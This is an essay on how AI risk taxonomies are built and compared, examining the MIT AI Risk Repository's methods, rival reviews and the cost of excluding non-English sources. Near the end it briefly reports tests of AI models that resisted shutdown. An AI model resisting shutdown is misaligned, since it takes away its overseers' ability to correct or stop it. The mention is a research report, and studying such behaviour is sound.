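A 2024 taxonomy by Cui and co-workers covers risks from systems built on large language models. According to one entry, the software tools that developers use to build a model are complex and "could bring threats to the developed LLM". For instance, a flaw in a widely used programming library might give an attacker a way into every model built with it.

Cui's entry does not fit well into any category in Weidinger's framework. "Information hazards" covers models that leak private information or correctly infer it, but an attacker might exploit the flaw to change the model's behavior without taking any information. "Malicious uses" has a subcategory for cyber threats, but it concerns people who use a language model to attack something else, while the target in Cui's entry is the model itself.

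To preserve the framework, a coder could have put the entry under malicious uses, and the word "cyber" would have made this look reasonable. The MIT team instead reported that threats to AI systems from their own vulnerabilities were among the most common misfits in the first 100 entries. It added a subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks, and renamed the surrounding area from "Information Hazards" to "Information & Security", and later to "Privacy & security". The subdomain's current description includes vulnerabilities in development tools and cites Cui's taxonomy for them.

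The team does not report which entries were in the first 100, so Cui's may have come later. Either way, the change shows how the method should work. Similar entries that did not fit the existing categories led to a new category with its own definition, so the coder did not have to broaden an old one.

The entry was also hard to classify in the causal taxonomy. Yampolskiy's pathways require a coder to decide whether the danger arose on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or from the system itself. Cui's wording does not settle this, because a programmer may have introduced the flaw by accident and an attacker may exploit it deliberately. Slattery and colleagues use the entry to illustrate the "other" option for entity, reasoning that either a human or an AI could exploit the tools. Such misfits led to a more precise category in the domain taxonomy, whereas the causal taxonomy places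 them under "other".

### What did the team change about the method, and what did it cost?

At Sheffield, the starting framework came from theories of health behaviour, while the data came from a separate literature of interviews and surveys. At MIT, both starting frameworks were also among the documents coded, so the team sorted Weidinger's categories into a scheme built from those same categories.

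This weakens one of the tests in the last step of the method. In the smoking review, the data supported every starting theme, which was informative because none of the studies had organized its interviews around the theories behind those themes. In the MIT review, Weidinger's own papers were certain to support the starting categories. The review was therefore very unlikely to find a starting theme with almost no data, as the cancer review did with cost and access.

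The Repository includes three papers by Weidinger and co-workers, which overlap heavily. A rough check of the published coding shows that each of the 13 subdomains inherited from them still has support from other documents if all three are excluded. The least common, unequal performance across groups, still appears in nine. Including the three papers therefore did little practical harm. The check does not show that the other authors reached these categories independently, because some of them had probably read Weidinger's work.

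A separate search for starting frameworks would not have solved the problem on its own. In the smoking review, a search for theories and a search for interviews found different documents. A search for frameworks of AI risk would return much the same documents as the MIT team's main search, because the review's data are themselves frameworks of AI risk. To find an independent starting point, the team would have had to look outside the field, perhaps at general classifications of industrial accidents or technological hazards. Such a framework would have fitted fewer entries, but seeing which parts of it remained after the synthesis would have been more informative.

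The team also chose one starting framework for each taxonomy, whereas Carroll and colleagues combined five in 2013. Combining just two would have given broader initial coverage. A 2022 framework for AI governance by Wirtz and co-workers was in the first set of documents, and it covers 14 of the current 24 subdomains, according to the MIT team's coding. Six of those are missing from the Weidinger paper: security attacks, loss of human autonomy, competitive dynamics, governance failure, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. Together the two frameworks cover 19 subdomains, compared with 13 for Weidinger's alone. This calculation relies on hindsight, since it uses categories the team developed later.

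The team added the missing subdomains anyway, because it needed them to classify the entries. Starting from a single framework had a more lasting effect on how the taxonomy is organized. Six of the seven domains are Weidinger's areas with new names. Most of the additions went into the seventh, which now contains 26% of the coded entries, on subjects from unreliable software to the welfare of AI systems. The team put AI welfare beside system failures by reasoning that "safety" could include the safety of AI from humans, which is a strained use of the word. Uuk and co-workers instead group AI that can suffer with harm to animals. Both groupings are possible, but the MIT version largely reflects a starting framework that had no place for AI welfare or system failures.

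Researchers at Sheffield chose a starting model for its relevance to the behaviour, the population and the setting. The MIT team also considered how often other authors had cited each framework. Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 papers were the two most cited documents in the first version, with 644 and 340 citations. Yampolskiy's paper was fifth in total citations, but it was also one of the oldest. In the first version's table of 21 highly cited documents, only one had fewer citations per year than Yampolskiy's.

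One advantage of a much-cited framework is that readers may already know its categories. But citations also reflect a paper's age and its authors' prominence, and they are a poor guide to how well its categories will fit risks listed in other papers. The team chose Yampolskiy's paper partly because it defined its categories sufficiently, then found that it did not define "deployment" and had to supply a meaning. The team also considered Yampolskiy's framework simple and comprehensive, and its other framework, Weidinger's, one of the most comprehensive available.

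The team could have measured fit directly by drawing 50 entries at random, coding them against four or five candidate frameworks, and counting how many did not fit each one. That would have taken 200 or 250 coding decisions, a modest addition to a project that went on to code more than 1,500 entries. Reporting the counts would also have shown readers how much the choice of framework mattered. If the counts had been about the same for several frameworks, the team could reasonably have used citations to choose between them.

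The MIT team did less than Carroll and colleagues to connect and test its categories. Carroll and colleagues ended with a model of how their themes influence one another. The MIT team can cross its two taxonomies to show, for example, that 77% of entries on fraud and scams describe deliberate human acts. But it acknowledges that the Repository does not capture interactions between risks, such as competition leading a company to release an unreliable system. Its notes on the iterations also do not report how the categories would change if weaker documents were removed. These omissions are minor for a catalogue but matter more to someone who wants to use the taxonomy to explain how harm comes about.

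### Are the categories complete, or just broad?

The Repository grew from 777 entries in its first version to 1,725 in the current one, but the team added only one subdomain, for multi-agent risks. This may be because the original 23 subdomains already covered nearly everything that authors write about, or because they were broad enough to include almost any new entry.

The team added nine of the 11 new subdomains to Weidinger's framework after coding the first 100 entries. The other 677 original entries led to only one more, made by dividing an existing subdomain. The number of categories would level off like this if the coder had found most of the important gaps early, or if there was nearly always somewhere to put an entry after the first revision.

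The split in the third round is modest evidence for completeness, because the team was willing to divide a subdomain when it saw different things inside it, even after coding hundreds of entries.

The treatment of harm to animals is evidence that existing categories absorb new subjects. The team's later additions included a 2023 framework by Coghlan and Parker on the ways AI can harm animals. The team assigned it only to the environmental harm subdomain, whose description gives the energy use of data centres and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware as examples. An animal injured by a driverless car or a farm robot does not fit that description well. The team gave multi-agent risks, also the subject of a specialist paper, their own subdomain, possibly because they account for about 45 entries. If a subject needs dozens of entries to get its own category, the number of categories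 will stay stable even as new subjects appear.

The share of entries that the team could not place has also risen. In the first version, the team left 71 of the 777 entries (9%) out of the domain taxonomy because they contained too little information. In the current version, 219 of 1,725 (13%) are uncoded. If the original coding has not changed, the team could not place 148 of the 948 new entries, or about 16%. An uncoded entry may be vague, may not describe a risk, or may describe a risk that the taxonomy does not cover. Only the third kind would be evidence that the taxonomy is incomplete, so the team should publish a reason for each uncoded entry.

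The 948 new entries are also a weaker test of the taxonomy than their number suggests, because they came from 31 documents, and entries from the same document tend to be about related subjects. If a category missing from the taxonomy were as rare as AI welfare (2 of 74 documents), and the new documents were a random sample, there would be about a 43% chance that none of the 31 mentioned it. The new documents are therefore reasonable evidence that the taxonomy has no large gaps in what authors commonly discuss, but weak evidence about rare subjects. In 2013, Carroll and colleagues avoided this kind of inference by not stopping when new studies seemed to add nothing, partly because it is difficult to decide when to stop and later studies can still contribute.

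On the present evidence, absorption explains at least part of the stability. Several checks would show how large a part.

One way to test the taxonomy is to look inside its biggest subdomains. "Lack of capability or robustness" contains about 120 entries. Someone who has not seen the taxonomy could sort them into groups and describe each group. If the groups were variations on one problem, such as systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, the subdomain would work as a single category. If they needed different definitions and remedies, the subdomain would be combining categories that a finer taxonomy would separate.

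Another test is to give coders entries that do not belong. The team could mix altered entries about other technologies with genuine ones, remove the names of the technologies, and see which subdomains coders assign both kinds to. For example, "Companies release new pesticides faster than regulators can assess them" is not a risk from AI, but with one word changed it would fit under governance failure. A subdomain that covers risks from any technology may still be useful, since weak regulation is a real problem for AI, but finding that new AI entries fit there is not evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

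The most direct check would be to reread the original 777 entries using the definition of multi-agent risks, a subdomain the team added later. The current tables list such risks for none of the first 43 documents and for five of the 31 added later. Either the early documents did not discuss these risks, or the team did not recode their entries after creating the subdomain. If none of the original entries fits the new definition, the subject was new to the collection and the team added a category when it needed one. If a dozen fit, the old categories had absorbed a distinct kind of risk, and the team noticed only when a specialist paper named it.

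## Would another way of synthesizing give different categories?

Best-fit synthesis starts from the categories of an existing framework, so the MIT team might have produced a different taxonomy with another method. They could have applied thematic analysis to all the data, not just the data that didn't fit the starting framework. They could also have used a procedure from information systems research, in which researchers revise a taxonomy until it meets conditions set at the start.

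Four other reviews of AI risk did not use best-fit synthesis, and they ended with 5, 6, 13 and 19 main categories. The reviews also had different research questions and covered different documents, so the method explains only part of the variation.

### Building categories from the data upward

In thematic analysis, reviewers attach a short label, called a code, to each passage that makes a relevant point. They merge codes that mean the same thing, group related codes into themes, and reread the passages to check that the themes fit. Many reviewers stop at "saturation", when further documents add no new codes.

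Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, followed these steps closely. He searched with 29 keywords, plus five prompts for an AI-based search engine, and collected the first 25 or 50 results each time. Of the 1,674 results, 162 qualified. Reference lists and later monitoring added 17 more, for a total of 179. Hagendorff coded these documents paragraph by paragraph, creating a new code for each new argument, principle or risk, and arranged the resulting 378 codes under 19 topics. The codes cover any statement about what ought to happen, so they include benefits and policy recommendations as well as risks.

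In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers accept that their own standpoint affects how they interpret the data. They found 85 articles through a computing database and 125 other sources through citations and targeted searches, then excluded 38, leaving 172. Two researchers independently recorded how each source described harm. The team merged codes such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped online stalking with nonconsensual sharing of explicit images. After three rounds of grouping, the team arrived at five types of harm.

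| Type of harm | What goes wrong | Initial codes | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Systems reinforce demeaning beliefs about social groups | 14 | 6 |
| Allocative | Systems distribute opportunities or money unfairly | 11 | 2 |
| Quality-of-service | Systems work less well for some groups | 10 | 3 |
| Interpersonal | Systems damage relationships, health, privacy or people's sense of control | 66 | 4 |
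| Societal | Systems harm information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | 68 | 5 |

The first three types were already standard terms in machine learning, and the team kept them so that its taxonomy would match existing usage. The team also used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms, which made both likely to emerge as themes. The three standard types hold only 35 of the 169 initial codes (21%), while the other 134 went into two very broad types. A team that grouped the codes by similarity alone would probably have divided them more evenly.

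Shelby and colleagues also replaced their 14 codes for representational harm with six subtypes from an earlier taxonomy of image tagging. They found one of these, "alienating social groups", in no other source in their collection. They therefore borrowed much of the structure for their thematic analysis, while the MIT team built much of its own for its best-fit synthesis, so the two methods were more alike in practice than their names suggest.

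### Two less formal reviews

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* names thematic analysis as its method, but the 2024 version relied on a rapid review of 86 papers and left the full coding for later. It organizes the findings into 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, guided by the EU AI Act's definition and examples of systemic risk.

Uuk and colleagues used the Act as an informal starting framework. Eight of their 13 categories have a clear counterpart among the Act's examples, including discrimination, democracy and loss of control. The five without one are environment, governance, power, irreversible change and harms to non-humans. Privacy violations and major accidents appear in the Act but did not become categories. Their tables do not show which papers support each category, so readers cannot tell how much of the list came from the literature and how much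 from the law.

McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, name no method of synthesis and write only that the risks "can be broadly categorised". In August 2020 they found 136 records in three databases. After screening these and checking reference lists, they included 16 journal articles, half of them philosophical discussions. Their six categories are:

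- AI escaping its owners' control
- AI with unsafe goals
- AI with poor ethics or values
- unsafe development, including a race to build the first system
- inadequate risk management and law
- existential risks

Unlike the other five categories, the last one describes how severe an outcome could be, and any of the other five could lead to an outcome that severe. A team with stated rules for what counts as a category might have noticed this and recorded severity separately.

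### A procedure with explicit ending conditions

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, supply rules of this kind. Theirs is the guide that Slattery and colleagues used to criticize existing AI risk classifications. It defines a taxonomy T as a set of n dimensions, each with at least two characteristics:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

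Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. MIT's causal taxonomy has this form, with entity, intent and timing as its dimensions.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a "meta-characteristic", the general feature that all the dimensions must describe. It depends on who will use the taxonomy and why. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible needs different dimensions from an auditor deciding what to test.
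2. Choose the ending conditions.
3. Either examine a sample of objects and group their features into dimensions, or propose dimensions from theory and check them against objects.
4. Compare the result with the ending conditions. If it fails any of them, repeat step 3, by the other route if that seems useful.

Some of the suggested ending conditions are objective. For example, the researchers must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, every characteristic must apply to at least one object, and the last round must not have added, merged or split anything. Others require judgement about whether the taxonomy is concise, comprehensive, easy to extend, able to distinguish between objects, and useful for explaining them.

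The MIT team would have needed another round under these conditions, because it split a subdomain in its last one. Nickerson and colleagues would call for another round after each change, to see whether it affected the other categories.

The procedure might also have produced a structure without the overlap between the MIT domains. In a taxonomy with separate dimensions, false information would be one characteristic and deliberate intent another, and a disinformation campaign would have both. Slattery and colleagues already record intent in their causal taxonomy, but they partly repeat it in the domains by limiting one misinformation subdomain to information that AI systems spread "inadvertently".

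Researchers who use explicit conditions can still arrive at different taxonomies. They choose which conditions to apply, and Nickerson and colleagues accept that different choices may lead to somewhat different results. Nickerson and colleagues aim for useful taxonomies and doubt that a "correct" one can be defined. A team can also meet the condition that every object must fit somewhere by adding an "other" option, as the MIT team did.

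Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that researchers applied the procedure inconsistently and didn't report it transparently enough. Of 160 papers that built a taxonomy, only 77 stated their ending conditions clearly. Uuk and colleagues planned to use the procedure in later versions of their taxonomy.

### The categories side by side

The table matches each review's categories to the closest MIT domain. It lists Shelby's interpersonal and societal harms by subtype, because those two types spread across several domains.

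| MIT domain | Uuk and colleagues | McLean and colleagues | Hagendorff | Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination | None | Fairness; harmful content | Representational; allocative; quality-of-service |
| Privacy and security | None (sources only) | None | Privacy; security | Privacy violations |
| Misinformation | Information | None | Hallucinations | Information harms |
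| Malicious actors and misuse | Security; warfare | None | Cybercrime | Technology-facilitated violence |
| Human-computer interaction | None (sources only) | None | Interaction risks | Loss of agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Economy; environment; governance; power | Unsafe development; inadequate management | Labour; sustainability; governance; art; copyright | Socioeconomic; environmental; cultural |
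| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Control; harms to non-humans | Loss of control; unsafe goals; poor ethics | Safety; alignment; transparency | None |
| No single close match | Democracy; fundamental rights; irreversible change | Existential risks | Education; evaluation; writing and research; miscellaneous | Health and well-being; political and civic harms |

All four reviews have at least one category under socioeconomic and environmental harm, but only because that domain is so broad. McLean's categories there concern competition and regulation, while Shelby's include pollution and labour exploitation.

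Slattery and colleagues coded all four reviews against their own 24 subdomains, which gives a finer comparison. Together the reviews cover every subdomain, but none appears in all four. Five appear in three reviews: unfair discrimination, overreliance on AI, environmental harm, governance failure, and AI pursuing its own goals. Seven appear in only one, including toxic content, AI welfare, and multi-agent risks. McLean's and Shelby's reviews share no subdomains.

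This coding cannot reveal subjects that have no category in the MIT taxonomy. Hagendorff's topic on education, for example, covers cheating on exams and students making less effort. The MIT taxonomy mentions plagiarism under fraud, but a teacher looking for effects on learning would find Hagendorff's arrangement easier to use.

Taxonomies can also use the same word for different risks. In Uuk's taxonomy, "security" means national and international security, including arms races. In Hagendorff's, it means attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

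The reviews also divide the same subject at different levels of detail. Uuk and colleagues have a single category for discrimination, while Shelby's team has three types. The three types are useful because an image search that stereotypes women, a hiring system that ranks men higher, and a speech recognizer that makes more errors with Black speakers need different tests and remedies. On advanced AI, most of what McLean's team divided into six categories would fit under two of Hagendorff's 19 topics, safety and alignment.

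Reviewers who reuse another review's broad categories can miss subjects within them. Hagendorff's fairness topic includes the concentration of power in large AI laboratories, which Uuk and colleagues treat as a separate category. The MIT team did not mark power concentration when it coded Hagendorff's paper, perhaps because it assigned each entry only to the most relevant subdomain.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a risk. Opaque AI systems and competitive races are sources of risk in Uuk's taxonomy but subdomains of risk in MIT's. The MIT team found 18 of its subdomains in Uuk's work, which has only 13 categories, so the team probably coded some of Uuk's sources of risk as risks.

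### Method, question or documents?

The questions the reviewers asked and the documents they included explain most of the empty cells in the table. McLean's team excluded articles about existing, narrow AI, so it was unlikely to find much on biased hiring systems. Shelby and colleagues defined harms as "adverse lived experiences" of systems in use, which largely excludes AI that nobody has built. They also finished collecting data in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Hagendorff's search covered the debate after its release, including the arguments over student essays and AI co-authors.

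Eligibility rules can have an even stronger effect. *AI Risk* (2026), a review of how people discuss the concept, excludes texts that list prominent risks without considering what "AI risk" means. The MIT team was looking for such lists, so two reviews of "AI risk" could have few documents in common.

Method has a clearer effect on how reviewers group subjects, which affects their counts. Hagendorff ranks topics by how often they appear in the literature, with fairness first, safety second and alignment ninth. The fairness category includes unequal access and the power of large companies, while worries about deceptive AI are divided between safety and alignment. Grouping these subjects differently could change the ranking for the same documents. Hagendorff also acknowledges that the choice of search terms affected the proportions.

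None of the four teams applied two full methods to the same documents. McLean and colleagues came closest by comparing their categories with an earlier scheme that divides risks and responses into three groups: how society responds, external limits on the AI, and its internal design. The race to build AI and inadequate management both fall under society, unsafe goals and poor ethics under internal design, and escape from control under external limits. They did not place existential risks in any group. The scheme merges some of their categories without splitting any of them. But they made this comparison after choosing their six categories, so it is weak evidence that another method would have led to compatible results.

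Salmon, Baber and colleagues, including five members of McLean's team, later took a different approach in *When tomorrow comes*. They imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence, and used two engineering methods to model the system and work out what would happen if parts of it or links between them failed. Their five categories were sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Goal alignment resembles the earlier category of unsafe goals, but enfeeblement has no obvious counterpart among McLean's six categories. The two studies used different methods and different material, so the difference in categories cannot be attributed to either one alone.

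On this evidence, a review's question and documents largely determine which subjects it covers, while its method has more influence on where the boundaries between categories go. This conclusion is tentative because the four reviews differed in question, documents and method all at once.

### An experiment that would separate them

To isolate the effect of method, several teams would have to synthesize the same documents for the same purpose. Researchers could draw 300 entries at random from the Repository, remove the names of the original frameworks, and recruit nine teams. Three teams would use best-fit synthesis with the same starting framework, three would use thematic analysis, and three would use Nickerson's procedure. All nine would have the same intended reader and maximum number of categories. Teams using Nickerson's procedure would choose one main dimension, so that every team put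 each entry in a single category.

The researchers could compare any two teams with the adjusted Rand index. For each of the 44,850 pairs of entries, they would check whether the teams agreed on whether the two entries belong together. The index corrects for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical groupings.

Nine teams form 36 pairs, nine of which share a method. Suppose the average index for those nine pairs is 0.6. If the other 27 also average about 0.6, changing the method as well as the team makes no more difference than changing the team alone. If they average 0.4, the method has an effect of its own.

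Using three teams per method also makes it easier to distinguish an effect of method from luck. Nine teams can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, so if method had no effect, the division by method would have a 1 in 280 chance of showing the largest gap. With two teams per method there are only 15 possible divisions, so even the clearest result would occur by luck about 7% of the time.

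The index also falls when one team subdivides another's category, so the researchers should check separately whether the narrower categories fit inside the broader ones. A reader can easily merge Shelby's three types into one category of discrimination, but categories that cut across each other are much harder to reconcile.

To measure the effect of the choice of documents, three more teams could use thematic analysis on 300 entries taken only from frameworks about advanced AI. All 12 teams would then sort the same 100 unseen entries into their finished categories. This would put the effects of changing the documents and changing the method on the same scale, so the researchers could compare them.

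The 16 articles in McLean's review would be enough for a pilot. The pilot would show, for instance, whether other teams also made existential risk a category or treated it as a possible result of the other five.

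## What is lost by reading only English?

The languages reviewers read also limit which documents they can synthesize. Slattery and colleagues left out non-English documents to save the cost of finding and translating them, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* also excludes them but gives no reason. Such rules are common in medicine too, where Jackson and Kuriyama found explicit language restrictions in 84 of 250 systematic reviews (34%).

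### Language, country and index

Complaints that a review is too Anglophone can refer to three biases. Language bias arises when reviewers exclude a document because it is not in English. Country bias arises when authors from a few countries dominate a collection, whatever language they write in. Index bias arises when the databases that reviewers search hold little from some regions. A Kenyan report in English passes a language filter, but reviewers will miss it if no database lists it and no expert mentions it.

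The MIT database search was subject to both language bias and index bias. It could find a Chinese article only if Scopus or a preprint server held it, if its title, abstract or keywords contained the English search terms, and if the database had labelled it as English. Dropping the language requirement would have added only articles that met the first two conditions.

Health reviews that look for non-English studies often include none. In *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, 128 of 129 child health reviews had looked for non-English studies, but only 15 included any. Those studies made up 34 of the 780 in the sample. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* describes a similar pattern in 300 Cochrane reviews, of which 39% searched for non-English studies and 15% included at least one. Some reviewers may have found none because no eligible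 studies existed, but others may have searched databases that held few non-English studies.

The 20 most cited documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository are all in English, but they come from six countries. Judging by the first author's institution, five are from China (counting Hong Kong), five from the United Kingdom, five from the United States, two each from Germany and Australia, and one from Turkey.

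This list is good evidence that an English-only review can include influential work from outside the English-speaking world. But it can't show whether there is language bias, because Slattery and colleagues had already removed everything in other languages. A framework written in Chinese could not have appeared, however often it was cited. The five documents from China come from researchers who chose to address an international audience, and they are mostly about the safety of language models. People who write in Chinese for Chinese regulators may be concerned about other risks.

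The list also does not rule out country bias. None of the first authors works in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Four of the five British entries come from Google DeepMind, so counting by the parent company's country would give the United States nine documents and the United Kingdom one. Dropping the English-only rule would not correct this kind of imbalance unless the reviewers also searched for documents from other countries.

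### What medical researchers found

Medical researchers have tested whether English-only reviews reach different conclusions, usually by removing the non-English studies from a review and recalculating its results. *The Effect of English-Language Restriction on Systematic Review-Based Meta-Analyses* (Morrison, Polisena and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the tests that used randomized trials. None of these tests showed a major difference in the pooled effect. Including trials in other languages made the pooled estimates more precise, as adding data usually does.

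A later group of researchers took 59 randomly selected Cochrane reviews that had no language restrictions. Twenty-nine of them included non-English publications, and removing these publications eliminated at least one whole study from 16 reviews. The missing studies, most of them small, had contributed to 40 outcomes, two of which changed in statistical significance. The original reviewers said they would have been less certain without these studies but would have reached the same conclusions.

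*Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications* (Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues, 2021) covers eight studies on the effect of excluding non-English publications. In the five that reported on statistical significance, the exclusion changed the significance of the result in 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9%), usually from significant to non-significant. The GRADE Working Group (2021) noted that the effect seems larger in complementary and alternative medicine, perhaps because more of that research is in other languages.

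The evidence therefore supports reading only English for most questions about conventional treatments, but it applies less well to subjects where research begins in another language. *Lessons from COVID-19 to future evidence synthesis efforts*, a published reply to the study of 59 reviews, pointed out that the study appeared during the COVID-19 outbreak, when reviewers should not ignore literature in other languages. Many of the earliest papers on the disease were in Chinese.

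### Averages can survive losses that inventories cannot

A pooled average changes little when reviewers leave out a small study. Suppose a non-English trial carries 5% of the weight in a meta-analysis, and its result differs from the average of the other trials by 2 deaths per 100 patients. Removing it changes the pooled result by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 deaths per 100 patients.

A review that inventories AI risks misses a risk only if it misses every document that mentions it. Suppose that 10% of eligible documents are in languages other than English and that every risk is equally likely to appear in any language. An English filter then has a 10% chance of removing a risk that only one document mentions, about a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of removing one that two documents mention, and a negligible chance of removing one that five mention. The filter is therefore most likely to remove rarely mentioned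 risks, which are often what reviewers hope to find with a broad search.

If some subjects appear mainly in one language, the losses will be larger than this calculation suggests. Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, found examples of this even in medicine. They examined 70 assessments of treatments and tests by a German health agency, which included 2,328 publications, 126 of them not in English. Removing those 126 changed the conclusions of only four reports, for 13 outcomes. For 12 of the 13, the agency could no longer reach a conclusion because no usable data remained.

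One of the four reports concerned a device for exercising the knee after ligament surgery, made in Germany and sold almost only there. The agency found only two studies of it, one in English and one in German. Hausner and colleagues still consider an English restriction reasonable for most topics, partly because all ten studies that affected conclusions had a high risk of bias. They recommend searching in other languages when a treatment is available mainly in one region.

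Conservation research is a closer parallel to an inventory, because reviewers want to know which species and places the evidence covers. In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages for tests of conservation measures. They found 1,234 eligible non-English studies, compared with 4,412 in English. Adding the non-English studies increased the number of species covered by 5% for amphibians, 9% for mammals and 32% for birds, and extended geographical coverage by 12% to 25%, depending on the animals considered. The non-English studies often had weaker designs than the English ones.

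Those percentages probably overstate what an English-only review of AI risk would miss. Many species live in one region, and local researchers may write about them only in their own language. *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation* gives the example of Japan's endemic and threatened bats, on which most information is available only in Japanese. A language model, by contrast, can leak personal data in any country where people use it, so research on that risk is less likely to be confined to one language. But some AI risks depend on local institutions, such as a country's labour laws or its rules on political speech, and an English-only review may miss more of the research on these.

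### Chinese documents that reach English readers late, or not at all

The Repository already contains one Chinese government framework. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 with an official English translation, so the document met the language rule. The committee published version 2.0 in Chinese and English in September 2025, so language cannot be the reason it is not among the Repository's 74 documents. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks and says much more than the first version about open-source models, jobs, weapons and loss of human control. It warns that a defect in an open-source model can spread to every product that developers build on it.

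Other Chinese documents are available in English only if outsiders translate them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services whose appendix lists 31 types of safety risk. Companies must show that at least 90% of a sample of their model's output contains none of them. The standard appeared online in June 2025, and the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is dated May 2026, 11 months later. CSET had translated earlier versions, so English readers knew roughly what to expect, but a reviewer who needed the final list would have had to read it in Chinese or wait for the translation.

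The list would have been useful because some of its content differs from English-language frameworks. CSET wrote that some of the 30-odd risks in a 2024 forerunner, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are widely recognized internationally. It described others, such as how a model should answer questions about China's political system, as specific to the censored Chinese internet. CSET's introduction to a later draft of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* lists criticism of the Communist Party's monopoly on power among the content the standard is meant to prevent.

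A coder could put this entry in the MIT taxonomy's subdomain for toxic content, which includes "inflammatory political speech". But the taxonomy also lists automated censorship as a malicious use of AI, and the Chinese standard requires companies to suppress some of the speech that would deserve protection from suppression under the MIT taxonomy. Coding the entry as toxic content would hide a basic disagreement about whether the risk is the speech or its suppression.

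For academic work, the database's language filter can matter more than the language of the text. Li, Qi and Fang wrote *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* in Chinese, with an English title and abstract. They borrow a model from ecology, treating generative AI as a source of stress on society, and assess how faithful its output is, how far it has spread and how well the authorities can respond. The English title alone matches all three blocks of the MIT search string, so if Scopus held the article, a repeat of the search would find it and the language filter would then remove it. The MIT team might have rejected the article anyway, because it concerns risk assessment.

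Governments often translate their own documents. France's data protection authority translated its 2017 report on the ethics of algorithms into English, and Japan's government did the same with its 2024 AI guidelines for business. CSET's translations reflect American interest in Chinese policy, and a framework by a small institute in Brazil or Egypt is less likely to be translated. A review limited to English therefore probably misses work by academics and campaign groups most, especially in languages that few foreign policy researchers follow.

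### One Chinese report against the 24 subdomains

*人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) is a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Its third chapter describes the risks and management problems that Chinese companies face. The table compares that chapter with the MIT subdomains. The matching is generous, and another reader might classify a few items differently.

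| Fit | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Clear match (12 subdomains) | Discrimination; toxic content; security vulnerabilities; false information; polluted information ecosystem; large-scale disinformation; overreliance; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency |
| Brief mention (4 subdomains) | Privacy; weapons and mass harm; fraud; effects on employment |
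| No counterpart in the chapter (8 subdomains) | Unequal performance across groups; loss of human agency; concentration of power; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; environmental harm; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |
| In the chapter, with no close MIT subdomain | Companies cannot see inside the models they adapt; a small safety department cannot coordinate a large company; developers lack shared safety tests; labels on AI-generated content do not carry over between platforms |

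The chapter covers 16 subdomains, while the average framework in the Repository covers eight. The items in the last row, which are the most interesting for a reviewer, are problems within and between companies. The MIT team could have placed them under governance failure, but its description of that subdomain is mainly about regulation failing to keep pace with AI. The team might also have excluded them as obstacles to managing risk.

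Everything in the last row also applies outside China. A European bank that adapts another company's model, for example, has the same difficulty seeing inside it. CAICT also takes many of its examples from English sources, including Palisade Research's tests of models that resisted shutdown and Stanford University's AI Index. That helps explain why so much of the chapter fits a taxonomy built from English documents. The more local material is evidence, such as the news platform Toutiao's report that it blocked over 930,000 items of low-quality AI content in 2024.

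Excluding the document would have deprived the Repository of some detail and a different emphasis, but probably not of a new domain. However, this is only one document, from an institute that follows the international debate closely. Lists by Chinese legal scholars or labour researchers might fit less well, and the result can't be extended to work in Arabic or Portuguese.

### Remedies and what they cost

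The easiest remedy is to accept every language that someone on the team can read. Jobin and colleagues did this in their review of AI ethics guidelines, accepting documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. This adds almost no work, but the choice of languages then depends on who is on the team.

Language models now translate a long report in minutes for very little money, so cost is a much weaker reason to exclude a document than it was in 2024. Errors in key terms remain a concern. The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) can mean "safety" or "security". The generative AI standard's own English title uses "security", whereas CSET's translators chose "safety" because the text is mostly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. The two words belong to different domains in the MIT taxonomy, so the translator's choice could determine how a coder classifies an entry. Reviewers should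 keep the original wording in the database and ask a native speaker to check the entries, which is far less work than checking the whole document.

A review team can test machine translation for this purpose on documents that have official translations. For example, the team could machine-translate the Chinese text of TC260's framework, have one person code the result and another code the official English, and count how often their codes match. Two more people would have to code the same English text to show how much coders disagree when translation plays no part. With only about 30 risks to code, the test would be rough. If 28 of 30 codes matched, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would run from about 79% to 98%.

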